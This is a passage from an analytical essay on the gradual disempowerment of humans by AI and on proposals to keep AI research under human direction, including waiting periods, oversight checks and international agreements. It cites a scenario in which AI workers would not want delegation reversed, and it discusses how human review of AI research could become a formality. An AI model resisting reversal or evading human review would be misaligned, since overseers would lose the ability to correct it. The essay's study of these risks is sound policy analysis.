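David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that formal ownership has failed to protect people before. English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Kulveit notes that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it.

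The English kings are a poor example of a gradual process. As a reader of Davidson's essay pointed out, Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what might happen if they refused. The aristocrats are a better example because they lost influence through ordinary commerce. But they became only slightly poorer, and AI would manage investments for today's owners much better than the aristocrats managed theirs.

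*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models elites who share wealth only as far as they must to prevent a revolt. Because the danger of revolt is temporary, people demand a lasting guarantee, such as the right to vote. The paper cites evidence that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when revolution looked more likely. If automated police made revolt hopeless, elites would lose this reason to share. They would still have to take the vote away or get around it, which is harder than never granting it.

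Davidson suggests giving everyone capital from AI taxes and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that doesn't depend on a new government decision each year. They would still rely on the state to protect their property. Someone who loses their savings today can look for work, but after full automation there might be none.

### What resource-rich states suggest

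Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. They can also use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that governments that depend on AI taxes will behave like those that depend on oil revenue. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi citizens live well but cannot vote their rulers out. Their situation is closer to the milder outcome, in which people have money but little influence.

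The link between oil and bad government is also uncertain. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it may hold only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada became industrial powers partly through resource revenue and stayed democratic. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Others contrast well-governed Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Simon Lermen objects in a comment on the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

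Norway shows that the outcome is avoidable. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, which *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) treats as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into shared wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so setting up such a fund before the money arrives may help. *Token Taxes* similarly recommends that governments pass AI taxes while they still need their citizens. But AI profits, unlike an oil field, can be moved abroad, so most countries would have less bargaining power than Norway had.

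The worst-governed oil states show what may happen when a government stops needing its people's taxes, but even they still need human soldiers, police and officials. No country has yet been able to do without its people's labour as well, so the full argument is untested, and Norway's success does not refute it.

### Is a slower takeoff safer?

A sudden takeover by AI might leave nobody able to respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study the problem. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it begins. They could also use more capable AI to find solutions, and they would have more incentive to act as more of them lost out. He concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait. Christiano also thought that fast progress would make these problems worse, but several years of warning would not have reassured him.

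A slower pace also gives people more opportunities to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies have unions, protest movements and political parties, which can slow a technology down or redirect it. He expects fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought the argument about gradual loss of influence to a general audience in October.

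Slower change may not be safer, mainly because each step may look reasonable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money. If people gave up 5% of their remaining influence every year, no single year would stand out, but they would have 60% of it left after ten years, 21% after thirty and 8% after fifty.

Christiano doubted there would be a clear moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and experts would have good reasons to disagree about whether the changes were bad. If governments were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify drastic action. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, without data behind it, in which governments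 around 2049 rush to rescue collapsing industries while people's economic role slowly disappears. Governments do often find it easier to act on emergencies than on slow decline.

A slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to build advanced AI, so no single one is likely to dominate, but more of them have to agree before any can safely hold back. Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that limits AI alone to fall behind, and think such limits will mostly buy time. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

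Time is also less useful if people cannot undo what they have done. Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to roughly 100 billion AI workers, they would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI that did not want it reversed.

A slower pace makes people safer if they can detect the loss early and still have the power to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Governments would need to compare these figures with a fixed starting point. If people lost 5% of their remaining influence each year, an alarm set for a 10% drop within one year would never go off, but one set for a 20% drop from the starting point would go off in the fifth year.

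## Keeping AI research under human direction by rule

Even if AI could sustain a loop of self-improvement, people could refuse to allow it. AI might still surpass human cognition through larger models and research that people direct. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments about how far AI may direct AI research, and governments began to consider rules. So far, none of these commitments reserves a specific part of the research for people.

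### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for managing the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra summarises as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
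- The plausible cause is that AI is automating the research, and not growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold measures only the speed of progress, so a company could cross it while people still chose every experiment.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company calls this rule an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of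 at least six weeks.

On 9 September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) defines this as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI, and says that it is not happening today. Lehane wants OpenAI to slow down if it cannot otherwise meet certain safety standards. But OpenAI's promise has no dates or numbers, and Lehane does not define "safely" or say who would decide.

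OpenAI is working towards recursive self-improvement while promising to be careful with it. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants people to remain part of the process and does not think greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

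### Proposals for law and international agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law that would impose a longer version of Anthropic's wait on every leading company, starting at 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend it substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

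OpenAI proposed international technical standards on 21 September. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the standards would measure how much autonomous research happens inside a company and define which automated processes should trigger immediate human review. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to make them law.

Narayanan would rather regulate fully closed-loop AI research than limit compute. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict large projects that people direct, and it could miss a self-sustaining loop, which needs no additional compute. But human direction is much harder to measure than compute.

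On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as control of a research project.

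On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, whoever does the research. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. But practice on checkable problems can make a model much better at research with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI has not proposed a first limit or said who would enforce it.

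### Who directs a training project

Companies do not agree on what a rule restricting recursive self-improvement would cover. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some apply the term to any case in which AI feeds into improving models, while others apply it only to fully autonomous work. Amodei describes a spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

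A hypothetical project shows how hard it is to draw a line on this spectrum. A company wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of text. Its team uses small models to test ways of filtering the text, then applies the best method in a full training run. The division of work in the table is typical of what Anthropic and OpenAI have described in 2026.

| Step | Who does it | What an inspector could check |
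|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | People | Written instructions |
| Propose experiments | People and AI | Who wrote each proposal, and which ones people rejected |
| Write the code | Mostly AI | Records of every change |
| Review the code | AI, then people | How long people spent on each change |
| Run the experiments | Mostly AI | Computing logs |
| Judge the results | People and AI | Whether people saw the data or only an AI's summary |
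| Approve the full training run | People | Who approved it, when, and on what evidence |
| Put the new model to work on the next project | People | The date of first use |

A rule that only people may write code would come too late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Giving that work back to people would slow the research considerably without giving them much more influence over its direction.

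Reserving the choice of goal for people would be easy but would achieve little. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, but it suggests that a company could obey such a rule by having someone write "make the next model better" once per generation.

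The full training run looks like a better step to reserve for human approval, because such runs are rare, expensive and leave records that an inspector can find. But if AI had done everything else, the person approving the run would be relying on AI's account of the work. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects the human role to shrink to reading experimental results and reports. Such a process would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, even if a human approved every generation.

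A rule meant to keep people in charge of AI research would have to reserve for them a real part in proposing experiments and judging results. People still have something to contribute to this work. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

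An inspector would have to tell whether the human reviewer is exercising real judgement or just approving proposals as a formality. If AI proposes 200 experiments a day and one person reviews them in eight hours, each gets an average of 2.4 minutes. Approving nearly all of them could mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them properly. The inspector could plant some flawed proposals and see how many the reviewer rejects, or ask the reviewer to explain a decision without help from AI. These checks would require the kind of inside access that Amodei proposes for evaluators, and they would have to continue as the research became harder to follow.

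A waiting period avoids most of these questions. The inspector mainly needs to know when the company finished training a model and when the model first worked on capabilities research. But the inspector also has to know what counts as capabilities research. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. Human feedback, for example, made models both safer and much more useful. During the wait, a company could call a project safety research and still learn from it how to build a more capable model.

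### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay has little effect because the company's other research continues, so the later training run can use better methods.

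The wait has a larger effect because it applies to each successive model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
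|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

Lifland gives the figures for 60 to 90 days as ranges, so the split between the last two rows is approximate. All these estimates come from one model and are very uncertain.

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 30% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back by about 14 days, since the same work would have taken about 46 days with the new model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The delay is therefore longer when the feedback from AI into research is stronger, which is useful in a rule meant to prevent runaway feedback.

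A 60-day wait would also limit the feedback to at most six rounds a year, which by Ord's argument rules out growth towards infinity. But Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", while Lifland's estimate generously assumes that it covers every small improvement. Ten improvements of 10% each, none significant by itself, would together make a model about 2.6 times as capable on whatever scale the regulator used.

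Whether four months is enough depends on what people need the time for. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but calculate that his proposed wait would add much less time than that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström compares the situation to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping.

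### Competition and secrecy

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. If a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, a rival that is less than 37 days behind and does not wait would reach it first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

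Amodei replies that good practices spread. When new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he says, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. A law would deal with competition within one country more reliably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is ahead. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules, but it is not an argument against waiting.

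Competition between countries is harder to solve. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety requires years of delay and that the lead is far too short to allow it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

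Such an agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that secretly continued could inherit the lead. Small experiments run by AI agents would be even harder to find. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would also slow research that people direct. Inspectors could at least count chips and measure electricity use, but they would need inside access to find out who had designed an experiment. A practical agreement might therefore set limits on each country's research compute, with closer inspection inside each country to keep research under human direction.

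### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI.

The size of this drawback depends largely on what the rule forbids. Anthropic's wait applies only to research on making future models more capable, so a new model could search for security flaws or help design drugs from its first day. A longer wait would still delay later, better models.

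Even a short delay could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, having it four months later would mean about a million more deaths. That is one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the risk is substantial will readily accept the delay, but only if researchers can use those four months to make AI safer.
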